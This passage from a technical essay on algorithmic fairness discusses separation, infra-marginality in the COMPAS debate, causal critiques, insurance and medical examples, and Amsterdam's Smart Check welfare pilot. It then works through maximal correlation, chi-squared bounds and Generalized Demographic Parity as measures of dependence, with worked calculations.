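The makers of COMPAS also made a more general point, which statisticians call the problem of infra-marginality. As with predictor C, accurate scores can produce unequal error rates, because error rates depend on both the threshold and how far people are from it. Suppose a court knows each defendant's exact chance of reoffending, which is either 30% or 70%, and flags everyone at 70%. Half of group a and a quarter of group b are at 70%, so the base rates are 50% and 40%, close to those in Broward County. The false positive rate is then 30% in group a and 12.5% in group b, and the false negative rate is 30% in group a and 56% in group b.

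These gaps resemble the ones in the COMPAS data, even though the court's scores are exact and it treats people with the same risk alike. Unequal error rates therefore do not prove that COMPAS scored Black defendants inaccurately.

A supporter of separation can accept this and still object to the outcome. People in group a who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group b, because the court can't tell them apart from people who would. The size of the gap depends on how much the court knows. If better information sorted the same defendants into risks of 10% and 90%, the false positive rates would be 10% in group a and 6% in group b, and the false negative rates would be 10% and 16%. *Classification* adds that if a group's error rates can't be improved relative to those of other groups, it is questionable whether machine learning is legitimate for that decision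 at all.

This is a better argument for measuring error rates than for equalising them. A court that can't get better information can equalise them only by ignoring risk or by treating people with the same risk differently according to their group.

### Different mechanisms behind the same data

Checking separation requires no knowledge of how a model works, so ProPublica could audit COMPAS without access to the program. But very different processes can produce the same data. If a lender's clerks throw away a tenth of the applications from one group, the approvals may look just like those of a lender whose computer has lost a tenth of that group's credit records. Separation fails in both cases, and we can't tell from the error rates which problem each lender needs to fix.

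Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, argue that separation also gives bad advice about which features to use. They work with causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. In their loan example, race affects hair colour and credit rating, while credit rating and the loan's interest rate affect repayment:

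hair colour ← race → credit rating → repayment ← interest rate

A prediction based on hair colour, interest rate or credit rating alone violates separation. Most people would object to using hair colour because it has no effect on repayment, but the interest rate seems harmless because it has nothing to do with race. The interest rate violates separation because, among people who repaid, those with high rates are more likely to have good credit ratings, and credit ratings depend on race. Similarly, when a car won't start, a full fuel tank makes a dead battery more likely.

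The lender can still satisfy separation by using race to cancel the dependence. Suppose the label Y is the amount repaid, in thousands of dollars, and credit ratings X are on a scale where the best prediction of Y is X itself, with an error variance of 1 in both groups. Ratings are normally distributed, with mean 6 and variance 1 in group a, and mean 4 and variance 3 in group b. For a group with mean μ and variance v, let ρ = v / (v + 1). Among people in that group who repaid y, the average rating is (1 − ρ)μ + ρy, which depends on the group. Baer and colleagues remove this dependence with the prediction

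R = (X − (1 − ρ)μ) / ρ + Z,

where Z is random noise that makes the variances equal. With these numbers, ρ is 1/2 in group a and 3/4 in group b, which gives

group a: R = 2X − 6

group b: R = (4X − 4) / 3 + Z, where Z has variance 2/3.

Among people who repaid y, R now has mean y and variance 2 in both groups, so separation holds. Two applicants with a rating of 4 can each be expected to repay $4,000, but the lender predicts $2,000 for the one in group a. For the one in group b, it predicts $4,000 plus or minus a random amount, typically around $800. Rescaling all predictions in the same way would preserve separation, but the two applicants would still get different predictions unless the lender ignored ratings altogether.

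Baer and colleagues liken the noise to "Harrison Bergeron", Kurt Vonnegut's story about a government that handicaps the gifted, and call separation "a fundamentally unhelpful fairness criterion". They would compare people with the same expected outcome given their features, rather than the same actual outcome. The prediction R = X passes this test. In practice, nobody knows the true expected outcome. The best possible prediction also passes automatically, however unevenly its mistakes fall across groups, so the test does not address the complaint of the defendants in Broward County.

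A drawback of causal graphs is that several usually fit the same data. People who disagree about which graph is right can still agree on an error rate.

### An insurance price that ignores the protected attribute

*A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that seems even more damaging. An insurer knows two features of each customer, X₁ and X₂, which are independent and standard normal. The protected attribute, A, is also standard normal and has a correlation of 0.1 with X₁ and 0.9 with X₂. Given all three, the customer's claim Y is normal with mean X₁ and variance 1 + X₂². X₁ therefore sets the average claim, X₂ affects how much claims vary, and A adds no information about the claim once the insurer knows the other two.

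The expected claim, and so the natural price, is X₁. An insurer that used A would set the same price, so there is no discrimination by proxy. The price still violates independence, separation and sufficiency.

To show that separation fails, the paper looks at customers with Y = 0. The variance of the price is 0.604 among all these customers and 0.520 among those with A = 0, so the distribution of prices depends on A even when Y is fixed. Most of the difference comes from X₂. Customers with A = 0 tend to have X₂ close to zero, which makes their claims less variable. For them, a claim of zero is therefore stronger evidence that the expected claim was close to zero.

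Lindholm and colleagues conjecture that in this model separation holds only if A is unrelated to both X₁ and X₂. If A is related to X₂ alone, the price is independent of A but still violates separation. The correlations may also be specific to one insurer's customers, so two insurers could charge the same price for the same risk while only one satisfies separation.

Separation fails in this stratum because the spread of prices depends on A. The average price is zero with or without the condition A = 0, so a weaker criterion that compared only averages would not detect the violation here. The paper suggests looking for weaker criteria. But the moral case for separation also assumes that people with the same label are equally entitled to a good outcome, and insurance claims are largely a matter of luck. A careful driver and a reckless one may both get through the year without an accident, and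 hardly anyone would conclude that they should have paid the same premium. The example is therefore a good reason not to demand separation in insurance, but a weaker reason where the label is a settled fact about a person, such as having a disease.

### Labels that cause the features

Diagnosis also provides the strongest causal argument for separation, because the disease causes the symptoms that a model uses to predict it. In *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, Makar and D'Amour (2022) consider a model that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. Pneumonia and the patient's sex both affect the image. If pneumonia is more common among men in the training data, the model may learn to treat signs of a male body as signs of pneumonia. Among patients without pneumonia, men would then get higher scores than women, which violates separation.

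Separation has a practical benefit in this setting. Write L(s, y) for the model's average loss among patients of sex s with label y. Its average loss over all patients is

Σ P(Y = y) · [P(female | Y = y) · L(female, y) + P(male | Y = y) · L(male, y)],

where the sum runs over both labels. Under separation, L(female, y) equals L(male, y), so the proportions of women and men no longer matter. The model performs equally well in a hospital where most pneumonia patients are men and one where most are women, as long as pneumonia is equally common overall and has the same effects on the image. Makar and D'Amour also prove that the most accurate predictor with this kind of stability satisfies separation. A hospital could therefore want separation even if it cared only about accuracy, provided it expected its mix of patients to change.

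Their second result assumes that the signs of pneumonia can be recovered from the image whatever the patient's sex. This is plausible for X-rays, but they point out that heart conditions look very different in the electrocardiograms of children and adults, so the result would not apply to age there.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows more generally how the right criterion depends on causal direction. It starts from the requirement that a prediction would have been the same if the attribute had been different, which is known as counterfactual fairness when the attribute is protected. If the label causes the features, any predictor that meets this requirement satisfies separation. If the features cause the label, and the label and attribute share a hidden common cause, the predictor satisfies demographic parity instead. If the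 features cause the label but the label and attribute are linked only by how the data were selected, the predictor satisfies separation, provided the attribute's influence on the features is irrelevant to the label.

The converse does not hold, so a model can satisfy separation and still change its predictions when the attribute changes. Veitch and colleagues also leave open whether choosing a fairness criterion in this way is ethically sound.

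Traag and Waltman reach the opposite verdict on a case with the same structure as the X-rays. Race and religiosity both affect church attendance, and a model predicts religiosity from attendance. The model violates separation, but they consider it fair because none of the causal effects is unjustified. Still, the model will overestimate the religiosity of people whose race makes them more likely to attend for reasons other than religiosity. If anything important depended on the prediction, those people would have grounds for complaint, and a test of separation would detect the problem.

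Even Baer and colleagues concede that separation works well when the label causes the features. Their example is an advertiser looking for programmers. Being a programmer leads people to visit Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, while visits to Pinterest reveal only gender. Separation rightly lets the advertiser use Stack Exchange visits but not Pinterest visits. But the advertiser probably records who clicked on the advertisement, not who is a programmer, and with clicks as the label even the Stack Exchange prediction violates separation. Baer and colleagues doubt that many real cases fit the pattern, since features usually come before the outcome. That is true of loans, reoffending and insurance claims, but not of diseases that are already present when the doctor takes the X-ray.

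### Conditioning on something other than the label

Separation compares people with the same label, but one can instead compare people who are alike in some other respect, W:

Ŷ ⊥ A | W.

If W is education, the criterion requires equal acceptance rates across groups among people with the same education, and allows any difference in rates between education levels. It avoids the problem of biased labels because it does not use Y. Its usefulness as a fairness criterion depends on the choice of W, and *Classification* warns against conditioning on a variable that the decision maker uses to discriminate.

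*Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, an American employment case that Traag and Waltman discuss, illustrates the danger. The company required a high-school diploma, which disadvantaged applicants of some races, and the court found that the business did not need this requirement. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of another have diplomas, and a company hires half of the diploma holders in each group and no one else. Hiring rates are equal among people with the same education, but the company hires 30% of the first group and 15% of the second. Baer and colleagues note that in the extreme case where W includes every feature a model uses, any deterministic model passes.

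Conditioning on W can also create a disparity where there is no discrimination. If one group faces obstacles to getting a degree, its members who succeed may be more determined than other graduates. An employer who values determination will then hire more of that group's graduates and appear to favour them, and an employer biased against the group may appear neutral. Traag and Waltman therefore criticise the common practice of controlling for every factor that might be relevant.

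Another problem is that the same value of W may mean different things in different groups. Lindholm and colleagues mention the waist-to-hip ratio, which insurers can use to predict health but which varies with sex, age and race. A man and a woman with the same ratio may not be equally healthy.

An analysis can condition on both W and the label. ProPublica ran a regression that held reoffending, prior crimes, age, sex and the seriousness of the charge constant, and found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score. This is stronger evidence against COMPAS than the raw error rates, but how strong depends on the controls. If the police record more crimes by Black people, controlling for prior crimes hides part of the disparity. If COMPAS uses legitimate information that the regression omits, the 45% is an overestimate.

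A more principled way to choose W is to decide which effects of the protected attribute are acceptable. In an example from Baer and colleagues, a college predicts which applicants would drop out. It is willing to use test scores, even though they are related to race, but is unwilling to use socioeconomic status. Race may therefore affect the prediction only through test scores, which in their causal graph means that the prediction must be independent of race given the test score. People may still disagree about W, but they will know that they disagree about whether using test scores is acceptable.

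### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

The argument about who is harmed by errors has influenced at least one city government. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation, which could involve home visits and demands for bank statements. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city tested the model for fairness and then tried it on real applicants in 2023. None of the model's 15 features explicitly recorded gender or ethnic background.

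Because a needless investigation can be distressing, the city wanted to spread wrongful ones evenly. The measure it chose was the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. Separation concerns the false positive rate, which is the share among applicants who had done nothing to warrant investigation. The choice made a considerable difference to how the first model looked:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
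|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, but their false positive rate was 70% higher. These figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones warranted investigation. At those base rates, equality on the city's measure would still have left blameless non-Dutch applicants about a third more likely to be flagged than blameless Dutch ones.

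The city then reweighted its training data to reduce the bias by nationality. Among applications that had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to the others. It did the reverse among applications that had not warranted investigation. In tests on past applications, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct, grew.

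From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, and the bias reversed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. It also led to more investigations but was not noticeably better at finding applications that deserved them.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess of investigations to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of actual applicants. Lighthouse Reports found no simple explanation for the reversal. The labels were also a problem because they came from past investigations, and the city admitted they were open to subjective interpretation. Equal error rates against those labels would have meant only that the model agreed with caseworkers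 equally often across groups.

The city announced in late November 2023 that it was shelving the project. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists Smart Check as out of use, but still includes the city's pre-pilot claim that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

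## How does maximal correlation measure dependence on a continuous attribute?

The audits of COMPAS and Smart Check compared error rates between a few groups. Age and income are continuous, so an auditor could only compare groups by inventing cutoffs. The Pearson correlation doesn't require groups, but it can miss curved relationships. Maximal correlation (HGR) doesn't require groups either, and it detects every kind of dependence. Separation is demographic parity within each label stratum, so this section starts with parity, the simpler case, which doesn't involve the label.

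### The best correlation after recoding

Suppose U takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and V = U². U could stand for young, middle-aged and old applicants, and V for the decisions of a lender that approves everyone except the middle-aged. Age fully determines the decision, but the Pearson correlation is zero because the approvals of young and old applicants cancel out.

Recoding U and V shows the dependence between them. In U, we replace both −1 and 1 by 1/√2, and 0 by −√2. In V, we replace each approval by 1/√2 and each rejection by −√2. The recoded variables are identical, so their correlation is 1.

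Maximal correlation is the highest correlation that recoding can produce:

HGR(U, V) = sup E[f(U) · g(V)].

The supremum, or least upper bound, is over all functions f and g for which f(U) and g(V) have mean 0 and variance 1. Under these conditions, E[f(U) · g(V)] is the Pearson correlation between f(U) and g(V).

The initials stand for Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi. *Universal Features for High-Dimensional Learning and Inference* (Huang, Makur and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to Hirschfeld, who extended earlier methods of Karl Pearson in 1935. Gebelein arrived at it independently in 1941, and Alfréd Rényi built on Gebelein's work. Other statisticians later reinvented much of the same analysis under the name "correspondence analysis".

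### Rényi's seven properties

Rényi (1959), in *On Measures of Dependence*, listed seven properties that a good measure of dependence should have and showed that maximal correlation has all of them. It is defined for any two variables that are not constant, is symmetric, and lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 exactly when the variables are independent and 1 whenever one variable determines the other. One-to-one recoding of either variable leaves it unchanged, so a lender gets the same value from ages as from dates of birth. For two jointly normal variables, it equals the absolute value of the Pearson correlation.

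Let f indicate whether U is below a value u, and g whether V is below a value v. If HGR is zero, f and g are uncorrelated, so P(U < u, V < v) = P(U < u) · P(V < v). This holds for every u and v, so U and V are independent.

Rényi noted that a measure proposed by Linfoot, which rescales mutual information to lie between 0 and 1, also has all seven properties, so they do not uniquely determine maximal correlation.

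*On the maximal correlation of some stochastic processes* (Chang and Chen, 2024) also notes that processing either variable never raises the maximal correlation. This is because any function of the processed variable is also a function of the original. The property is especially useful for fairness. If a lender's scores have a low maximal correlation with age, then so do all decisions based only on those scores, whatever threshold the lender sets and however an auditor groups the ages.

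### Computing maximal correlation from a table

A search over all possible functions sounds hopeless, but for variables with finitely many values it reduces to linear algebra. Baharlouei, Beirami and colleagues (2019), in *Rényi Fair Inference*, rely on a theorem that Witsenhausen published in 1975. Make a table B with a row for each value of U and a column for each value of V, and fill it with

B(u, v) = P(U = u, V = v) / √(P(U = u) · P(V = v)).

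HGR(U, V) is the second largest singular value of this table.

The largest singular value of a table is the highest value that the sum

Σ x(u) · B(u, v) · y(v)

can reach when x and y are vectors of length 1. The second largest is the highest value it can reach when x and y must also be perpendicular to the vectors that gave the largest. To connect this with maximal correlation, set x(u) = √P(U = u) · f(u) and y(v) = √P(V = v) · g(v). The sum then equals E[f(U) · g(V)], and the vectors have length 1 when f(U) and g(V) have a mean square of 1.

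With no other condition, setting f and g to 1 everywhere is optimal and gives a singular value of 1 for any two variables, dependent or not. Requiring f(U) and g(V) to have mean 0 is the same as requiring x and y to be perpendicular to this trivial solution, so the maximum becomes the second largest singular value.

A table with two rows and two columns has only two singular values, and their product is the absolute value of the determinant. Since the larger one is 1, the other is

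|P(1, 1) · P(0, 0) − P(1, 0) · P(0, 1)| / √(P(U = 1) · P(U = 0) · P(V = 1) · P(V = 0)),

where P(1, 0) is short for P(U = 1, V = 0), and so on. This is the absolute value of the phi coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation of two binary variables. Recoding gains nothing here because any function of a binary variable is linear.

Predictor S, which satisfies separation, approves 672 of the 1,200 applicants in group a and 456 of the 1,200 in group b. The maximal correlation between acceptance and group is therefore

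(672 × 744 − 528 × 456) / √(1,200 × 1,200 × 1,128 × 1,272) = 0.18.

The maximal correlation is 0 for predictor P, which satisfies demographic parity, and 0.51 for predictor C, which satisfies sufficiency. These values are close to the gaps in acceptance rates only because the groups are equally large and the predictors approve roughly half of all applicants. If group b supplied 5% of the applicants and S kept the same acceptance rates, the maximal correlation would be 0.08.

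### Yes-or-no decisions and continuous attributes

Baharlouei and colleagues show that the calculation becomes simpler when one of the variables is binary. Let q be the overall acceptance rate and q(a) the acceptance rate among people with A = a. Their result then amounts to

HGR(Ŷ, A)² = Var(q(A)) / (q · (1 − q)).

The result is stated for attributes with finitely many values, but it also holds for continuous ones because the best recoding of A is always the acceptance rate at each value of A.

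The lender described earlier approves 30% of applicants in their twenties, 70% of those in their thirties and 50% of everyone older. Comparing applicants under 40 with the rest showed perfect parity. If a quarter of applicants are in their twenties, a quarter in their thirties and half are older, the approval rate has a variance of 0.02 across ages. Dividing this by 0.25, the variance of the approval decision, gives a squared maximal correlation of 0.08, so the maximal correlation between approval and age is about 0.28.

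The formula also helps to interpret a small value. Suppose HGR(R, A) is 0.1, where R is the score and A is age. No decision based on R can have a higher maximal correlation with age, and q · (1 − q) is at most a quarter, so the standard deviation of the acceptance rate across applicants' ages is at most 5 percentage points, whatever threshold the lender chooses. If an auditor splits the applicants by age into two equal halves, their acceptance rates differ by at most 10 points. The guarantee is weaker for small groups, and an age group with 5% of the applicants could have an acceptance rate 23 points away from everyone else's.

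### When a value of 1 concerns very few people

A small group can also raise the maximal correlation. Suppose one applicant in a thousand is over 90, and a lender gives a score of zero to all of them and nobody else. The maximal correlation is then 1, even if age and score are independent among the other applicants, because f can mark people over 90 and g can mark scores of zero. The recoded variables must have variance 1, so a rare group counts as much as a common one if the score reveals who belongs to it. An auditor might welcome this sensitivity, because the lender is shutting out everyone over 90, but a value of 1 is not evidence that age affects most applicants.

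Maximal correlation can be 1 solely because of dependence in cases whose probability approaches zero. Chang and Chen give an example, which is an exception to the statement in *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression* (Giuliani and Lombardi, 2025) that HGR is 1 exactly when some pair of functions makes the recoded variables identical. Let M and N be independent Poisson counts with mean 1, and let U = M − N and V = M − 2N. When U is large, N is almost certainly zero, so V almost certainly equals U. The correlation between the indicators of U = m and V = m therefore approaches 1 as m grows. The maximal correlation is 1, but no pair of functions reaches it.

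### The chi-squared bound

Chi-squared divergence measures how far a joint distribution is from the product of its marginals:

χ² = Σ [P(U = u, V = v) − P(U = u) · P(V = v)]² / (P(U = u) · P(V = v)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. Expanding the square shows that χ² is the sum of the squared entries of table B, minus 1. For any table, the squared entries have the same sum as the squared singular values. Call the singular values 1, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. The 1 cancels, which leaves

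χ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + … ≥ σ₁² = HGR².

If either variable is binary, only σ₁ remains, so the two sides are equal. Rényi proved the inequality for continuous variables too, and called √χ² the mean square contingency.

The bound is useful in training because χ² is a sum or integral, so computing it does not require finding the best functions. Mary and colleagues use χ² as a fairness penalty. If training reduces it to zero, the maximal correlation must also be zero.

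For two jointly normal variables with correlation ρ, the singular values after the first are |ρ|, ρ², |ρ|³ and so on. Adding up their squares gives

χ² = ρ² / (1 − ρ²).

At a correlation of 0.1, HGR² and χ² are both about 0.01. At 0.5 they are 0.25 and 0.33, and at 0.9 they are 0.81 and 4.26. So for normal variables, the bound is almost exact near independence and very loose when dependence is strong. A χ² penalty will therefore penalize a model that is far from parity much more heavily than an HGR² penalty will.

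In *Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness*, Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022) object to using such bounds to compare models, because a model with a lower bound may not be less biased. The table shows how two models, K and M, sort applicants into low, middle and high scores. The three age groups are equally large, and each entry is the number of applicants out of every 30 in an age group.

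| | K, low | K, middle | K, high | M, low | M, middle | M, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 19 | 10 | 1 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Middle-aged | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Old | 1 | 10 | 19 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

For model K, the singular values after the first are 0.6 and 0, so HGR² and χ² are both 0.36. For model M they are 0.5 and 0.5, so HGR² is 0.25 and χ² is 0.50. Model M is fairer by maximal correlation, and model K is fairer by chi-squared divergence.

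The measures disagree because maximal correlation counts only the strongest pattern, while chi-squared divergence adds up all of them. In K, the only pattern is that scores rise with age. In M, scores rise with age less steeply than in K, but middle-aged applicants are also concentrated in the middle band. This disagreement can persist as dependence weakens. If M assigned more and more applicants to a band at random, χ² would remain exactly twice HGR².

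### Equal averages are weaker than independence

Demographic parity, R ⊥ A, holds exactly when HGR(R, A) = 0. This condition applies to attributes of any type, and Shilova and colleagues count maximal correlation among the most common fairness measures for continuous attributes.

Much of the research on continuous attributes uses a weaker condition than independence, mean demographic parity, which requires only that the average score E[R | A = a] be the same for every a. Maximal correlation lets us recode both the attribute and the score. If we recode only the attribute, the highest correlation we can reach is the standard deviation of E[R | A] divided by that of R. Rényi called this the correlation ratio, and it is zero exactly when all the averages are equal. For yes-or-no decisions it equals the maximal correlation, so equal averages are enough for independence, but they are not enough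 for scores in general.

Suppose that ages and scores, both rescaled to run from −1 to 1, are spread evenly over a disc, as in an example from Rényi. The average score is zero at every age, so mean demographic parity holds. But applicants in the middle of the age range have scores anywhere from −1 to 1, while the youngest and oldest all have scores close to zero. The maximal correlation is 1/3, which is the correlation between the square of one variable and the negative of the square of the other. A lender that approves scores above 0.5 would accept a quarter of applicants in the middle of the age range and nobody whose rescaled age is below −0.87 or above 0.87.

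Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, argue that the weaker condition, equal average scores at every age, is sometimes the right one. Independence also requires the scores to have the same spread, extremes and shape at every age, which can make predictions less accurate even when the averages are already equal. Their examples are salary recommendations and credit scores, where people may want similar averages but not identical distributions. They measure violations by the variance of E[R | A], which is the squared correlation ratio multiplied by the variance of the scores.

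The argument is convincing for salaries, because the recommended amount itself matters to the person who receives it. It is less convincing for credit scores, because lenders usually compare these with a threshold, and equal averages then allow outcomes like the one in the disc.

### Generalized Demographic Parity

The best-known rival to maximal correlation for continuous attributes also compares averages. Jiang and colleagues proposed Generalized Demographic Parity (GDP), which measures how far the average score at each value of the attribute lies from the overall average:

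GDP = E | E[R | A] − E[R] |,

where the outer average is over the values of A. For a binary attribute, this is the gap between the two groups' averages multiplied by 2 · P(A = a) · P(A = b). The acceptance rates of predictor S are 56% and 38%, each 9 points from the overall rate of 47%, so its GDP is 0.09.

Jiang and colleagues object to maximal correlation mainly because nobody can estimate it reliably. Existing methods replace it with a bound or train neural networks to search for the best functions, and neither approach guarantees an accurate answer. Kong and colleagues also write that there is no known way to estimate it accurately for continuous attributes. Rényi had already acknowledged that it is often difficult to calculate, even when the distribution is known.

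Maximal correlation is also difficult to estimate from a sample, as Giuliani and Lombardi explain. If 1,000 applicants all have different ages, measured to the day, and different scores, some function maps each applicant's age exactly to their score. The maximal correlation in the sample is then 1, even if age and score are independent in the population. Every estimator therefore has to restrict which functions are allowed, and the estimate depends on the restriction.

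Computing GDP does not require the search for functions. To estimate the average score at age 40, Jiang and colleagues average all applicants' scores, giving more weight to applicants closer to 40. If the average score changes smoothly with age, the mean squared error of the GDP estimate shrinks in proportion to N^(−4/5), where N is the number of applicants. If ages are divided into bins instead, the error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to N^(−2/3).

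They also tried GDP as a fairness penalty when predicting income in the Adult census data, with age as the protected attribute, and violent crime in American communities, with the share of Black residents as the attribute. In both tasks, the GDP penalty gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than the chi-squared penalty of Mary and colleagues. Training with the chi-squared penalty was also unstable, and increasing its weight did not always make the model fairer. However, the experiments scored fairness by GDP, which gave an advantage to the models trained to reduce it.

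GDP becomes impractical when there are many protected attributes. Its published estimator evaluates the average score on a grid with 18 values for each attribute. Petrulionyte and colleagues calculate that the ten demographic attributes in their version of the communities data would require 18¹⁰, or about 3.6 trillion, grid points. They avoid the grid by training a second neural network to predict the score from the attributes.

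GDP's more basic limitation is that it compares only averages. It is zero for the ages and scores that fill a disc. For the lender that gives everyone over 90 a score of zero, the maximal correlation is 1, but GDP is about 0.001 if the other applicants average 0.5.

An auditor can partly avoid this problem by applying GDP to decisions instead of scores, which a more general definition in Kong and colleagues' paper allows. GDP compares acceptance rates at a threshold t if R is replaced by a variable that is 1 when R > t and 0 otherwise. If GDP is zero at every threshold, the score is independent of the attribute. In the disc, this would reveal the disparity at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0, where the lender accepts half of the applicants at every age.

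## How is maximal correlation conditioned on the true label?

Predictor P accepts 47% of applicants in both groups, so the maximal correlation between its decisions and group membership is zero. But it accepts 70% of repayers in group a and 90% in group b. Computing the maximal correlation separately for repayers and for defaulters reveals this difference. An auditor who wants a single number must combine the two values, and different ways of combining them can rank models in opposite orders.

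### Maximal correlation within one label stratum

For people with the label y, the definition is

HGR(R, A | Y = y) = sup E[f(R) · g(A) | Y = y],

where the supremum is over all functions f and g for which f(R) and g(A) have mean 0 and variance 1 among these people. This is the ordinary maximal correlation, computed as if the stratum were the whole population, so it keeps all the usual properties.

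For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, this is again the absolute value of the phi coefficient. Predictor P approves 504 of the 720 repayers in group a and 324 of the 360 in group b, which gives

|504 × 36 − 216 × 324| / √(720 × 360 × 828 × 252) = 0.223.

Among defaulters it approves 60 of 480 in one group and 240 of 840 in the other, and the same calculation gives 0.184. For predictor S, which satisfies separation, both values are zero.

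HGR(R, A) limits how much acceptance rates can vary with the attribute. Similarly, the value among repayers limits how much the true positive rate can vary, and the value among defaulters does the same for the false positive rate. For a yes-or-no prediction, equal opportunity means that the value among repayers is zero.

A perfect predictor gives everyone in a stratum the same prediction, so no function of the prediction has variance 1 there. *On Conditional Correlations* (Yu, 2019) sets the correlation with a constant to zero. This is correct because a perfect predictor satisfies separation.

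### Three ways to combine the strata

The simplest summary is the largest value in any stratum. If the label takes finitely many values, this is the maximum over the values with positive probability. If the label is continuous, such as the amount repaid, it is the essential supremum, the smallest number that HGR(R, A | Y = y) exceeds only on a set of labels with total probability zero. We need the essential supremum because any exact amount has probability zero, so changing the distribution of scores at a single amount could change the ordinary supremum without changing the joint distribution of the data.

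The second summary is the average, weighted by how common each label is:

Σ P(Y = y) · HGR(R, A | Y = y).

The third is the average chi-squared divergence,

Σ P(Y = y) · χ²(R, A | Y = y),

where χ²(R, A | Y = y) is the divergence within the stratum. As before, computing it requires no search for the best functions. For a continuous label, integrals replace both sums.

The table applies all three to the earlier predictors. Repayers are 45% of the 2,400 applicants.

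| | S | P | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGR, ignoring the label | 0.18 | 0 | 0.51 |
| HGR among repayers | 0 | 0.223 | 0.478 |
| HGR among defaulters | 0 | 0.184 | 0.383 |
| Largest value | 0 | 0.223 | 0.478 |
| Average | 0 | 0.202 | 0.426 |
| Average chi-squared | 0 | 0.041 | 0.184 |

The three summaries agree that C, which satisfies sufficiency, is further from separation than P, which satisfies demographic parity.

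Some researchers weight the strata equally instead. *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (Grari, Charpentier and Detyniecki, 2022) does this for insurance, where the label is the number of claims a customer makes. Few customers make several claims, so equal weighting gives those customers far more influence than weighting by stratum size would. The paper also suggests merging rare counts, for example into 0, 1, and 2 or more. This makes the estimates steadier but, as with other merged labels, can hide differences between the people in a merged stratum.

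### A single formula for all strata

Conditional maximal correlation can also be written as one optimisation over the whole population:

HGR(R, A | Y) = sup E[f(R, Y) · g(A, Y)],

where E[f(R, Y) | Y] = 0 and E[g(A, Y) | Y] = 0.

The functions now take the label as an input, and their mean must be zero in every stratum. We can make any function with finite variance meet this condition by subtracting its average in each stratum. *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery* (2012) calls the results "residual" functions, meaning what remains of a variable after removing the part that the label predicts, and traces the idea to work by Daudin in 1980.

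For example, predictor P's decision, coded 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, averages 0.767 among repayers and 0.227 among defaulters. Subtracting each group's average turns an approval into 0.233 for a repayer and 0.773 for a defaulter. The value is larger for defaulters because they are approved less often.

The formula still needs a condition on the variances, and two versions are in use. One fixes the variance over the whole population:

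E[f(R, Y)²] = E[g(A, Y)²] = 1.

The other fixes it within every stratum:

E[f(R, Y)² | Y] = E[g(A, Y)² | Y] = 1.

The first version yields the largest value, and the second yields the average. To see why, let s(y) and t(y) be the standard deviations of f and g in stratum y. Dividing by them gives functions with variance 1, so the definition of maximal correlation implies

E[f(R, Y) · g(A, Y)] ≤ Σ P(Y = y) · s(y) · t(y) · HGR(R, A | Y = y).

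If the variance is 1 in every stratum, s(y) and t(y) are both 1 and the right-hand side is the average. We can reach that average, or come as close as we like, by choosing the best functions separately in each stratum.

If only the overall variance is fixed, the products s(y) · t(y) can differ between strata, but their average is at most 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The right-hand side therefore cannot exceed the largest value in any stratum. We reach that value by setting f and g to zero outside the worst stratum and scaling them up within it. For predictor P, f and g are zero for defaulters and have a variance of 1/0.45, or about 2.2, among repayers. The result is 0.45 × (1/0.45) × 0.223 = 0.223.

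Both versions come from information theory. Ardestanizadeh and colleagues fixed the variance within each stratum in *Linear Sum Capacity for Gaussian Multiple Access Channels with Feedback* (2010), which studies how much information several senders can transmit over a shared channel. Yu fixed the overall variance and proved that the result is the largest value across strata, which is how Beigi and Gohari had defined conditional maximal correlation. Yu credits the 2010 paper with introducing the concept, but its definition agrees with Yu's only when the maximal correlation is the same in almost every stratum.

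### Why the functions must depend on the label

The functions f and g must have mean zero in every stratum. Otherwise, both could be the same function of the label. They would then be perfectly correlated, and the measure would be 1 for any prediction and any attribute, as Ardestanizadeh and colleagues point out.

The opposite mistake is to keep the requirement but not let the functions depend on the label. A footnote in the insurance paper by Grari and colleagues defines f as a function of the prediction alone, with mean 0 and variance 1 given the label. For a yes-or-no prediction, let TPR and FPR be the true and false positive rates among all applicants. The function then has to satisfy

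f(1) · TPR + f(0) · (1 − TPR) = 0

f(1) · FPR + f(0) · (1 − FPR) = 0.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

(f(1) − f(0)) · (TPR − FPR) = 0.

If the two rates are unequal, f(1) must equal f(0), and either equation then makes both zero. The only function with mean zero in both strata is therefore zero everywhere. It cannot have variance 1, so there is nothing to maximise over. Anyone who recorded the result as zero would conclude that every informative yes-or-no predictor, including P and C, satisfies separation.

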